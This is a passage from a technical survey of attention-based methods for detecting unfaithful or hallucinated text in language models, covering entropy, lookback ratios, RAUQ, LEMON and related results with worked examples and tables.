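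When a head shifts its attention from a document to a shorter response, the entropy of the full row can fall because the attention has fewer tokens to spread over. Low full-row entropy can therefore mean that the head gave the context little attention. With a leaflet of 30 tokens and a response of 300, the same shift raises the entropy from 3.87 to 4.39. The sign of a full-row score can thus flip with the relative lengths of document and response, even if the head shifts its attention in the same way.

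Two more cases show that the same entropy value can arise in many situations. The table gives each head's weight on the document, the response and the first token, in that order.

| What the head does | Weights | Entropy of the full row | Entropy within the document | Mass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads thinly over the whole document | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 4.94 | 6.91 | 0.71 |
| Moves 0.20 to the response | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 4.08 | 6.91 | 0.43 |
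| Focuses on five document tokens | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| Does almost nothing | 0.07 / 0.03 / 0.90 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.70 |

The nearly idle head has the lowest full-row entropy, lower even than the head focused on the five relevant tokens. So a plain average of this entropy over heads would partly measure how many heads are idle.

Entropy within the document avoids this, but it stays at 6.91 in the first two rows, even though attention moves from the document to the response. It can therefore complement the mass share but not replace it. For their entropy baseline, Qi and colleagues compute one value for the context and one for the generated tokens in each head. The entropy variant in *AggTruth* still partly depends on the mass share, because it includes an extra entry for the weight outside the passage. It would fall from 4.15 to 2.68 on the same move from document to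 response.

### Diffuse attention and misplaced confidence

The argument for treating high entropy as a warning sign is that the softmax spreads attention widely when the context lacks the evidence needed. If the leaflet states the price, the key vector at that position should match the query much better than the others do, so the softmax gives it most of the weight. If the leaflet doesn't mention children, no position matches well, so the scores are similar and the weights are nearly equal. Qi and colleagues describe this as the intuition behind earlier entropy-based detectors, although their own "December" example goes against it.

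There is evidence for this view when the model has a source to attend to. Aiersilan finds higher first-layer entropy for hallucinated HaluEval-QA answers, but the effect does not carry over to data without an evidence passage. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Their attention over the image patches mostly has low entropy when they name an object that is in the picture, and substantially higher entropy when they hallucinate one.

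A high entropy in that result may mean that the heads attend to different patches, even if each head is sharply focused. This is because the paper averages the attention of all heads in a layer before taking the entropy, which is never lower than the average of the heads' separate entropies. For example, if 32 heads each put all their weight on a different patch, every head has an entropy of 0, but their averaged attention has an entropy of $\ln 32$, or 3.47.

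Low entropy could be a warning sign because an attention head can focus on the wrong thing. Suppose the leaflet gives opening hours for Tuesday to Sunday and a visitor asks about Monday. The words "10 am" closely match a question about opening times, so a head may attend mostly to them and the model may answer "10 am". Van Dijk (2026) hypothesizes in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* that hallucinations come with attention concentrated on misleading tokens, while near-uniform attention appears where the model lacks knowledge.

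Both kinds of error could easily occur in the same answer. A score with a fixed sign would then catch one kind and rank the other as especially safe.

A classifier trained on labelled answers can learn from the data whether high or low entropy signals an error. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems, without passages. They call their measure unsupervised, and its formula needs no labels, since it is the standard deviation across layers of each layer's entropy, averaged over heads. But the reported accuracy comes from a logistic regression trained on labelled solutions, with this and other attention features as inputs. For the larger model on the MATH-500 problems, a high maximum entropy predicted a wrong answer and a high mean entropy predicted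 a right one. The two might still point the same way if used alone, because mean and maximum tend to rise together and a regression on such a pair often uses the difference between them. The classifier was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.66 on 254 problems, against 0.58 for one based on output probabilities.

### What machine translation had already tried

Translation researchers faced the question of sign several years earlier with a different kind of model, the encoder-decoder. It has one network that reads the source sentence and another that writes the translation. The writing network attends to the source through cross-attention and to its own earlier words through a separate self-attention. Each cross-attention row covers only source tokens and sums to one, so there is no response weight to compare with the source weight and therefore no context share. Only the distribution of weight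 over the source can vary.

Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, used attention entropy as a training-free confidence score for recurrent translation models. They reasoned that a confident model connects each translated word to one or two source words, so their "absentmindedness penalty" is the average entropy of the attention rows. The printed formula gives a positive number, but their worked values are negative. Values nearer zero mean sharper focus: a good translation scored -1.08, and one unrelated to its source scored -2.81.

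Human judgment supported the penalty only weakly. Volunteers compared two systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.12 into Latvian and -0.20 into English. Rikters and Fishel noticed that the score penalized good translations that didn't follow the source word by word. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018), a follow-up on the same kind of score, describes the opposite failure. When a system copied source text instead of translating it, each output word matched one input word and attention was perfectly sharp. One such case had a confidence of 95%, which dropped to 25% once the score included a penalty for overlap with the source.

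Translation models' probabilities were generally less reliable when attention was diffuse. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compares the models' confidence with their accuracy for attention rows of low and high entropy. The gap between the two was larger at high entropy in four of five models. In the fifth, which translates German to English, the gap over all tokens was smaller at high entropy (2.3% against 3.8%), but it was larger when the comparison used only the most confident predictions.

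Transformer models produce a cross-attention row for every head in every layer, and Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* that it isn't clear which one to use. They propose taking either the minimum or the average entropy over all heads and layers, neither of which requires labels.

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, chose what looks like the opposite sign. They average the last layer's rows over all heads and all translated words, which gives one distribution $\pi$ over the $n$ source tokens, and measure its distance from uniform:

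$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \pi_j - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

A large distance counts as a sign of hallucination. Rikters and Fishel wanted focused rows, whereas this score rewards attention that is spread out. The two are compatible because one looks at single rows and the other at their average. Here are three patterns for a source of four tokens and a translation of four:

| Attention pattern | Average entropy of the rows | Distance of the averaged row from uniform |
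|---|---|---|
| Each translated word attends to its own source word | 0 | 0 |
| Every translated word attends to the full stop | 0 | 0.75 |
| Every translated word attends evenly to everything | 1.39 | 0 |

Attention in a good translation looks most like the first pattern. Row entropy can't distinguish that pattern from the second, and distance from uniform can't distinguish it from the third.

The test data were 3,415 German-English translations from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022), 294 of which professional translators marked as hallucinations. The paper also tested the popular belief that a translation is probably hallucinated if most of the attention goes to the marker that ends the source sentence. Almost all the translations flagged this way were correct, which is another reason not to treat a sink as a sign of hallucination. Counting the source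 words that received almost no attention worked much better, and the model's average log-probability for its own output worked better still.

On the same translations, distance from uniform had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.83 for log-probability. A threshold that caught 90% of the hallucinations would also have flagged 72% of the other translations. The score was very good at finding translations unrelated to the source (0.96) and much worse at finding those partially related to it (0.72) or those with repeated phrases (0.70). It was not fitted to labels, but its sign was based on published observations about hallucinated translations, including earlier results on this data set.

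Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues also tried a score with no preference for sharp or flat attention. It compares a translation's averaged attention row with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length, drawn from a pool of 250,000. The score is the mean distance to the four nearest, so any unusual pattern scores high. The AUROC was 0.84 overall and 0.88 for repeated phrases, and combining both scores gave 0.87. The method needs no hallucination labels, but it needs an automatic quality metric to pick the good translations.

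The preference for evenly covered sources should not transfer to question answering. A translation has to account for every word of its source, but the answer "8 euros" needs only one line of the leaflet, so a faithful answer will usually leave most of the document unattended. A head in a current language model can also shift weight from the document to the response or the sink, which isn't possible in a translation model's cross-attention.

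### Wrong answers and distance from uniform

At each generated token, Van Dijk's study measures the KL divergence from uniform of each head's attention over the prompt and the answer so far. Averaging over the answer gives one number per head, and a logistic regression trained on labelled answers learns which heads to use and with what sign. The detector is still fully supervised, even though the statistic is simple and a penalty pushes most of the regression's weights to zero.

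The tests used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. Only one of the four data sets came with passages:

| Data set | Task | Passages supplied | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice on common misconceptions | No | 0.891 to 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | No | 0.835 to 0.846 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | Yes, cut to 2,048 tokens | 0.778 to 0.804 |
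| GSM8K | School mathematics | No | 0.767 to 0.945 |

Most of these results therefore concern closed-book errors or mistakes in arithmetic. Even the HotpotQA labels do not measure faithfulness, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference. If the cut removed the deciding passage and the model still produced the right answer from its training, that answer would be labelled correct despite being unfaithful. As future work, Van Dijk suggests comparing answers written with and without retrieved passages.

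Van Dijk measured the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence in each answer. Wrong answers had higher values at all three, with the largest gap at the 99th, while typical rows differed much less between right and wrong answers. Higher divergence means lower entropy for a given length, so this result fits misplaced confidence better than missing evidence. Van Dijk warns that it cannot be turned into a rule such as "high divergence in this head means a wrong answer", and leaves a version without a trained classifier to later research.

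Answer length is another possible explanation for the gap. The divergence can't exceed $\ln T$, and it comes close to that ceiling in a head with a strong sink, where nearly all of a row's weight is on one token. The most extreme values therefore depend on the number of tokens. With a prompt of 40 tokens, the ceiling is 3.78 after an answer of 4 tokens and 4.28 after one of 32, the longest allowed for TriviaQA. Wrong answers on TriviaQA tend to be longer. Van Dijk reports an AUROC of 0.36 for answer length as a predictor of correctness, or 0.64 with the sign reversed. That is well below what the classifier achieves, so length can't be the whole explanation, but it may account for some of the shift in the extremes.

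The claim that the signal concentrates on factual words also calls for caution. Van Dijk finds that 73% of the words in the top 1% by divergence are named entities. But that top 1% is only about 15 words, and named entities made up 67% of all the generated words in the analysis (961 of 1,445).

The prompt-only test may be the most important result for faithfulness. Using TriviaQA and Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk trained the classifier only on attention within the prompt and obtained an AUROC of 0.767. Attention during the answer gave 0.871, and both together gave 0.822. Prompt length alone performed close to chance. So a good part of the signal was present before the model wrote an answer. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous questions or missing context may be the cause. Perhaps the model also processes questions about unfamiliar subjects differently. Either way, that part of the signal reflects the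 question, not whether a particular sentence in the answer has support. A detector that relies on it could flag every answer to a hard question, including those that copy the document correctly.

### Diffuse in some models, self-focused in others

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the same closed-book questions, with no passages supplied, and found that the direction depends on the model. It used 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 3,610 from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with a manual check on 87% to 92% of 100 prompts, depending on the model.

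In LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more diffuse when the answer was wrong. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, entropy hardly differed between right and wrong answers, but in most heads, tokens in wrong answers attended more to themselves, especially in the later layers. Most heads in LLaMA and Mistral showed the reverse, though less clearly. Jalilifard and colleagues describe both the diffuse attention and tokens' increased attention to themselves as impaired context sharing, meaning that tokens don't get the information they need from earlier ones. "Context" here means all the earlier text, which in these tests is the instructions, the question and the answer so far.

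Their entropy is not that of a single row. They treat the whole attention map of a head as one distribution over pairs of tokens and compute its joint entropy. If each token's weight on itself counts, every one of the $n$ rows sums to one, and the joint entropy works out as

$$H_{joint} = \ln n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of row $i$. Length enters twice, through $\ln n$ and through the rows, which have more room to spread as the text grows. The authors describe their features as independent of response length. That is true of how many features there are, but not of their values.

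Answer length may explain the finding about diffuse attention. Jalilifard and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any small part of it is wrong, and longer answers have more chances to go wrong. Their second measurement, the Forman-Ricci curvature of the attention map, also fits this explanation. Curvature is a quantity from graph theory that is low when information has to pass through a bottleneck. By the paper's reasoning, more evenly spread attention should mean higher entropy and a smaller bottleneck penalty, and therefore higher curvature. But in LLaMA, wrong answers had higher entropy and lower curvature. Longer answers would produce both, because the penalty adds up terms over all neighbouring tokens. The paper doesn't report a comparison at equal length, so this remains a guess.

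For detection, they trained a linear classifier on the joint entropy and on percentiles of "outgoingness", which is low when tokens attend mainly to themselves. AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 across models, question sets and sampling temperatures. Adding entropy to the outgoingness features raised it by only 0.4 to 1.7 points. The gains were no smaller for Phi-4 than for LLaMA, although average entropy in Phi-4 barely differed between right and wrong answers. A classifier with a separate weight for each head can use small differences that have opposite signs in different heads and cancel out in an average. A training-free average loses these differences, so using it with the sign that suits LLaMA would probably detect few wrong answers in Phi-4.

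## Can heads, layers and signs be chosen without labels?

Building a score from the attention of LLaMA-2-7B's 1,024 heads requires choosing which heads to use and deciding whether a high value means the answer is faithful or unfaithful. Recent methods can choose heads and layers without labels from the model or task being tested, with little loss in accuracy. But their accuracy is modest, and much of it comes from the probabilities the model gives its own words rather than from attention. Choosing the sign is harder because, among the heads that carry a signal, a high value indicates faithfulness in some and unfaithfulness in others. The clearest evidence for this comes from the experiment that introduced the lookback ratio.

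### The Lookback Lens experiment

Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4o compared each response with its document and listed the unsupported phrases. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Human checkers reviewed its verdicts on 70 summaries from another data set, XSum, and on 50 answers, and by majority vote accepted 97% and 94% of the verdicts respectively.

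The researchers averaged each head's lookback ratio over each stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 averages. They tested it on two versions of the task. In the easier one, each item is either a phrase that GPT-4o marked or a stretch of clean text, such as everything before the first marked phrase. In the more realistic one, each item is one of the overlapping eight-token windows described earlier. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on hidden states, the vectors that the model passes from layer to layer. The table gives AUROC on held-out data from the training task and on the other task.

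| Trained on | Input | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Answers | Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Summaries | Lookback ratios | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Summaries | Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

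The 0.66 is the most useful number for scanning new text, where nobody has marked the spans in advance. Marked spans are also easier to classify for reasons unrelated to attention. The clean stretches tend to be long and the marked phrases short, and text before the first error comes earlier than the error. The lookback ratio drifts with position, so the classifier could exploit this difference in position.

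Changing tasks may not fully explain the drop from 0.87 to 0.66 on windows. When Chuang and colleagues trained a detector for LLaMA-2-13B on 2,499 other questions from Natural Questions and tested it on the original ones, it reached only 0.637 on windows. A detector trained on summaries did almost as well on the same questions (0.608). This comparison is imperfect because the 2,499 training questions came with one document each instead of three. Neighbouring windows also share seven of their eight tokens. If the held-out half consisted of separate windows and not separate responses, the test would have contained near-copies of the training items, which would inflate the same-task figures, including the 0.97 for hidden states.

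The classifier still helped steer generation. Chuang and colleagues trained it on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, sampled eight candidate continuations of eight tokens at each step, and kept the one it scored as most factual. This raised the share of correct XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% and the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 71.2% to 74.2%.

### Heads that point in opposite directions

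Logistic regression gives each head a positive or negative weight. A positive weight means that more attention to the context counts towards "factual", and a negative weight means that more attention to the response does. To find out how many heads matter, the researchers ranked them by weight and retrained the detector on only some of them. These are the AUROC values on marked spans when the detector moves to the other task:

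| Heads kept | Answers to summaries, 10 heads | Answers to summaries, 100 heads | Summaries to answers, 10 heads | Summaries to answers, 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weights of either sign | 0.712 | 0.828 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
| Most positive weights | 0.651 | 0.754 | 0.663 | 0.744 |
| Most negative weights | 0.595 | 0.744 | 0.664 | 0.730 |

With all heads the values are 0.853 and 0.820. A hundred heads come close if they include both signs, but do clearly worse if they are all of one sign. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads ground the answer in the context and that the negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. This fits one example they plot, where the lookback ratio falls in the most positive heads and rises slightly in the most negative ones as the model invents the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century".

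A head with a negative weight may not have a reversed sign when used alone, because the regression may only be using the difference between two heads that rise and fall together. The ablation shows that the detector needs both positive and negative weights, but not how many heads have a reversed sign when used alone.

The results are less sensitive to the choice of layers. Among blocks of four layers, the best were layers 13 to 16 and 17 to 20 of 32, with AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81. The first four layers reached 0.70 or 0.64, depending on the direction of transfer, and no block matched the full set.

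The learned weights also carried over to the larger LLaMA-2-13B, which has 1,600 heads. The researchers ran both models over the same responses, written by the 7B model, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the 7B model's head values from the 13B model's. That step needs no labels, only text. The old classifier then worked on the translated values:

| Training and test | 13B detector, marked spans | 7B detector, marked spans | 13B detector, windows | 7B detector, windows |
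|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, tested on summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries, tested on answers | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Other answers, tested on answers | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

Labels for one model can therefore be used for a second model from the same family. Performance drops only slightly on windows, but it was lower there to begin with.

### What a plain average loses

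The simplest rule without labels is to average all heads and treat a low context share as a warning. But if an unfaithful span lowers the lookback ratio in some heads and raises it in others, the changes partly cancel. Suppose such a span lowers the ratio by 0.02 in 60 heads, raises it by 0.02 in 40 and leaves the other 924 unchanged. Each head also varies randomly and independently from span to span, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

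| What the analyst knows | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average of all 1,024 heads | 0.54 |
| Which 100 heads respond | Average of those 100 | 0.61 |
| Which heads respond, and in which direction | Average of the 60 minus average of the 40 | 0.92 |

In this example, finding the right heads helps little without knowing their signs. If all 100 heads moved in the same direction, even the average over all 1,024 would reach 0.67. Real heads don't vary independently, so the numbers would differ, but heads with opposite signs would still cancel out.

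How much signal is lost by averaging over heads depends on the statistic. Matys and colleagues found that the total weight on the passage was higher for clean text in most heads, so averaging that statistic should lose less than averaging lookback ratios. For van Dijk's divergence from uniform, no single direction held across heads.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues use an average of this kind as a baseline for a different problem, predicting from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model to produce harmful content) will succeed. They average the attention from the last prompt token to the system instructions over all heads and layers, and predict that the attack will work when this attention is low. Over six models the mean AUROC was 0.585 (range 0.473 to 0.678). That is weak, but it is better than the averages of two detectors whose weights were fitted to labels from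 the other five models (0.501 and 0.472).

Layers are easier to choose in advance. An analyst can use the middle third of the layers in every model, which is roughly where the *Lookback Lens* blocks did best. This still depends partly on labels, because the preference for middle layers comes from earlier labelled experiments on other models, but it doesn't require new labels. Exactly which middle layers are used also seems to matter little.

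### RAUQ and attention to the preceding token

Another option is to choose a head by how it behaves on the answer being scored. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) does this with RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification). RAUQ ignores the document and uses only the attention weight each response token puts on the token just before it.

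The idea came from looking at attention maps. Asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1 8B answered with a falcon, although the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most heads gave the preceding token little weight throughout. Head 25 gave the preceding token a large weight at every word except "falcon", where it dropped sharply. Vazhentsev and colleagues then compared correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA. The head with the most attention to the preceding token separated them clearly, while averaging over all heads in the layer mostly hid the difference. Attention to tokens more than two places back was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers.

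The method has four steps, for an answer $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

1. In each layer $l$, pick the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token:

$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{l,h}_{i,i-1}$$

2. Give each token a confidence. For the first token it is the probability $P(y_1)$ that the model gave it. After that it mixes the token's own probability with the confidence of the token before, weighted by attention:

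$$c_l(y_i) = \alpha\, P(y_i) + (1-\alpha)\, a^{l,h_l}_{i,i-1}\, c_l(y_{i-1})$$

3. Average $-\ln c_l(y_i)$ over the tokens to get an uncertainty for the layer.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the middle layers, which are layers 10 to 22 in Llama-3.1 8B.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, every token has a probability of 0.9, and the chosen head puts 0.7 of its weight on the preceding token. The confidence settles at 0.41. If the weight drops to 0.1 for one token, that token's confidence falls to 0.21, even though its probability hasn't changed. Confidence then recovers gradually, to 0.30 and 0.35 for the next two tokens. The gradual recovery is deliberate, because a model can give a high probability to a word that follows from an earlier mistake.

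In RAUQ, strong attention to the model's own last word counts as reassuring, which is the reverse of what the context share would suggest. The two ideas are compatible if they concern different heads. RAUQ's chosen heads sound like the ones with negative weights in *Lookback Lens*, though nobody seems to have compared them directly. It is also unclear which row of the attention matrix RAUQ uses, because Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the weight both as attention while the model generates token $i$ and as attention from token $i$ to the one before, which are different rows.

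The head rule is stable. In 11 of the 13 layers used, the head it picked most often was the same for French-English translation as for CoQA, a set of questions about passages. Choosing one fixed head per layer with 100 labelled examples per task gave a mean score of 0.394, against 0.395 for the automatic rule. The choice of layers also mattered little. On six data sets, the middle third scored 0.380, all layers together 0.377, and the best single layer 0.385, though finding that layer requires labels.

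These scores are prediction rejection ratios. The analyst discards up to half of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measures how much the average quality of the rest improves. Random discarding would score zero, and a perfect ranking would score one. The table compares RAUQ with perplexity, which is RAUQ without attention or recurrence, on all twelve data sets and on the three that test summarisation.

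| Model | RAUQ, all data sets | Perplexity, all data sets | RAUQ, summaries | Perplexity, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.428 | 0.419 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.213 | 0.253 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.392 | 0.375 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.181 | 0.180 |

The summaries are the best test of faithfulness because an automatic metric compares each one with its document, while most of the question sets measure quality as agreement with a reference answer. On summaries, RAUQ's gain over perplexity is small for two models, zero for one and negative for Qwen. Over all tasks, RAUQ's AUROC is 0.716 and perplexity's is 0.710. RAUQ adds less than 1% to running time and ranks well in many settings, but these results give little reason to think that attention to the preceding token adds much information about the document.

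The ablations on Llama-3.1 8B support that reading. Attention Score, an earlier method, averages the logarithm of this weight over all heads and over both the prompt and the answer. Its mean score was 0.069. Restricting it to the answer raised the score to 0.101, and also applying RAUQ's head rule raised it to 0.144, which is double the original but still very low. Adding token probabilities and the recurrence raised it to 0.413, but perplexity alone scored 0.370.

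Small differences in these tables may be unreliable. The default version of RAUQ has a mean of 0.413 in one table and 0.388 in another, and its score on CNN/Daily Mail is 0.45 in some tables and between 0.15 and 0.19 in others.

### What the designers tuned

RAUQ has no fitted weights, but Vazhentsev and colleagues used labels in several places. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 using only Llama-3.1 8B and a small sample of data from outside the test tasks, and kept that value for every base model. For models trained to follow instructions, they set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a confidence based on the entropy of the model's next-word distribution. They chose the entropy version because it scored higher on the data sets they report (0.400 against 0.367). They chose the maximum over layers partly because it beat the median by 0.001 on the test data. RAUQ therefore belongs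 near the top of the middle grade of supervision.

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, attention has only a small influence. On two instruction-following models, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, RAUQ's mean score was 0.379, while the average entropy of the next-word distribution alone scored 0.365. On summaries, plain Attention Score did best of all methods, scoring 0.321 and 0.230 against RAUQ's 0.196 and 0.150. This fits poorly with the claim that averaging over all heads hides the signal. However, Attention Score includes the prompt, so it may be detecting which documents are hard to summarise instead of which summaries went wrong.

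Fitted detectors do better when their labels match the task and much worse when they don't. When trained on the same task, the *Lookback Lens* classifier scored a mean of 0.495 across ten data sets, against 0.432 for RAUQ. When it was trained on all the data sets except the one under test, its mean score fell to 0.166, and the best supervised method in that setting scored 0.279. Learned head weights seem to be tied to the tasks they were trained on.

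RAUQ also misses some errors that the model makes confidently, and choosing different heads is unlikely to fix this. On TruthfulQA, 95% of the 20 answers with the highest uncertainty were wrong, but so were half of the 20 with the lowest, mostly because the model repeated common misconceptions.

### A few labelled examples

Choosing heads with a small labelled sample is risky because there are so many to choose from. With 50 faithful and 50 unfaithful examples, the AUROC of a useless head varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 1,024 independent useless heads would reach about 0.69 by chance, and with 500 examples of each kind it would still reach about 0.56. Allowing either sign raises these maximums slightly. An analyst who picks the best head on such a sample has to test it on new examples or restrict the search beforehand, such as to the middle layers.

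A small sample is safer for adjusting a detector that already works. Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that a few labelled examples from a new model improved LEMON, their detector for unseen models.

### LEMON on unseen models

LEMON addresses the fact that head numbers have no fixed meaning. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines their outputs, leaves the model's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 13 in one model to correspond to head 13 in another. The mismatch between LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the single token mentioned earlier also appeared when Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison on 104 words that both models had hallucinated in RAGTruth. The correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

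They first tried to match heads one by one without labels from the new model. Each layer was paired with the layer at the same relative depth, and within each pair they matched heads whose average lookback ratios were closest. LEMON drops the matching and applies the same small network $f$ to every head, averages the results over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads, and passes the average to a second network $g$:

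$$\text{score} = g\!\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} f(x_{l,h})\right)$$

Here $x_{l,h}$ describes how head $h$ in layer $l$ attends. The score doesn't depend on the order of the heads. If $f$ returns its input unchanged, the score is a plain average. Because $f$ can be nonlinear, it can treat a head that attends heavily to the prompt differently from one that attends heavily to the answer. In principle, a head's role and sign could therefore depend on how it attends rather than on its index.

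LEMON's inputs are fairly coarse. It groups the response into windows of eight tokens and merges the whole prompt into one unit, so it can't distinguish the document from the question. It discards attention weights below 0.1, so attention spread thinly over a long document is lost. It also receives the average probability that the model gave the tokens in each window.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on RAGTruth responses from five of six models and tested on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. The labels came from RAGTruth for three of the models and from Qwen2.5-32B for the other three.

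| Detector | Mean AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, heads in their original order | 0.515 |
| Hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios, heads matched | 0.571 |
| Word probabilities, no training | 0.598 |
| LEMON, separate processing of each head | 0.694 |

Head matching helps, but it still performs worse than word probabilities, which need no training. LEMON is about ten points better than those probabilities, with scores ranging from 0.648 for Mistral-Nemo to 0.755 for LLaMA-2-13B. It scores 0.656 without the probabilities and 0.645 with only the probabilities, so attention and probability contribute similar amounts. A version that treats head numbers as meaningful scores 0.587, so treating the order of heads as arbitrary accounts for a large part of the gain.

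The same trained detectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.677 on ten other models that answered questions without any document, compared with 0.538 for word probabilities. This suggests the signal isn't specific to faithfulness.

LEMON is a fitted classifier, so it is not training-free. It uses labelled answers from other models instead of the model being tested, which is useful when that model is newly released. It adds only 6% to 8% to the running time of LLaMA-2-13B, mostly from extracting the attention weights.

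### Which tokens to score

Some of an answer's tokens are more informative than others, and choosing among them can also require labels. The simplest option is to average over all tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared several ways of combining token scores for Llama-3.1 8B. The mean of the logarithms scored 0.413, the median 0.346 and the sum of the logarithms 0.198. The sum does badly because it grows with the length of the answer. The exception is MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose answers have at most three tokens, where the sum does best.

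Reading only the last token avoids averaging. LEMON does this for jailbreaks, taking one score at the end of the prompt. That works because its network passes information forward from every earlier token. A raw attention row does not accumulate information from earlier rows in this way. The last row of a 200-token summary contains the attention weights from the final position, so a mistake 150 tokens earlier could be detected only if it affected those weights.

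Scoring only names, numbers and other key terms should reduce dilution in long answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared Focus, an existing method that scores only named entities and unusual keywords, with a simplified version that scores everything. They tested both on four models. The simplified version did better in all 16 comparisons on four data sets with short answers, but Focus did better in seven of eight on the two sets with long free-text answers, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. A short answer often consists of little more than the key term, so there is nothing to filter out. The simplified version also drops a second model that Focus uses, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

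A filter also needs a rule for names with several tokens. LLaMA-2-7B writes "Sunday" as one token and "Thursday" as three. The first of the three nearly determines the other two, so averaging over all of them weakens any signal the first one carries.

The bigger problem is that the filter leaves out some claims. In the museum answer, "children enter free" contains no name or number, so a detector that scores only names and numbers would skip it.

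## How accurately do these statistics find unfaithful text?

Attention statistics detect unfaithful text fairly well when a classifier is trained on them with labelled data. Classifiers that combine the attention entropy or the lookback ratio of every head reach an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 on single tokens from three older open models. Scores without fitted weights are much less consistent. The simplest is close to chance on RAGTruth, and a more elaborate one, which uses up to 100 labelled answers to pick its heads, ranges from 0.56 to 0.96, depending mostly on the test set.

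Qi and colleagues (ICML 2026) give the best comparison because they tested several statistics on the same models, data and labels. They also propose their own statistic, which measures how jagged attention is.

### High-frequency energy

The method treats a head's attention weights like a sound recording, with token position in place of time. The calculation for one response token goes as follows.

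1. Take the row behind the token and cut it into the part on the context and the part on the response so far.
2. Apply the discrete Fourier transform to each part, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. Slow waves describe gradual rises and falls along the text. The fastest possible wave alternates between high and low at every token, which is 0.5 cycles per token.
3. Set every wave slower than a cutoff to zero. Qi and colleagues settled on 0.45 cycles per token after comparing cutoffs across their models and data sets.
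4. Transform the rest back into a sequence $z$ over the $n$ positions and take its length as a vector:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j^2}$$

5. Do this for every head. LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads and two parts per row, so each token gets 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression turns them into one score.

Suppose a head gives 0.20 of its attention to each of four document tokens and 0.05 to each of four others. Then $\rho$ is 0 if the four heavy tokens come first and 0.21 if heavy and light tokens alternate. The context share and the entropy are the same in both cases.

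Copying the right word can produce jagged attention that looks much like unstable attention. A single spike contains waves of every frequency, so a head that puts half its weight on the leaflet's "8" and none elsewhere in a long document has a $\rho$ of about 0.16. The classifier therefore has to learn what a high value means in each head. Because the formula doesn't rescale the weights within each part, $\rho$ also partly reflects the context share. If a head halves its weight on the document without changing the pattern, $\rho$ halves too.

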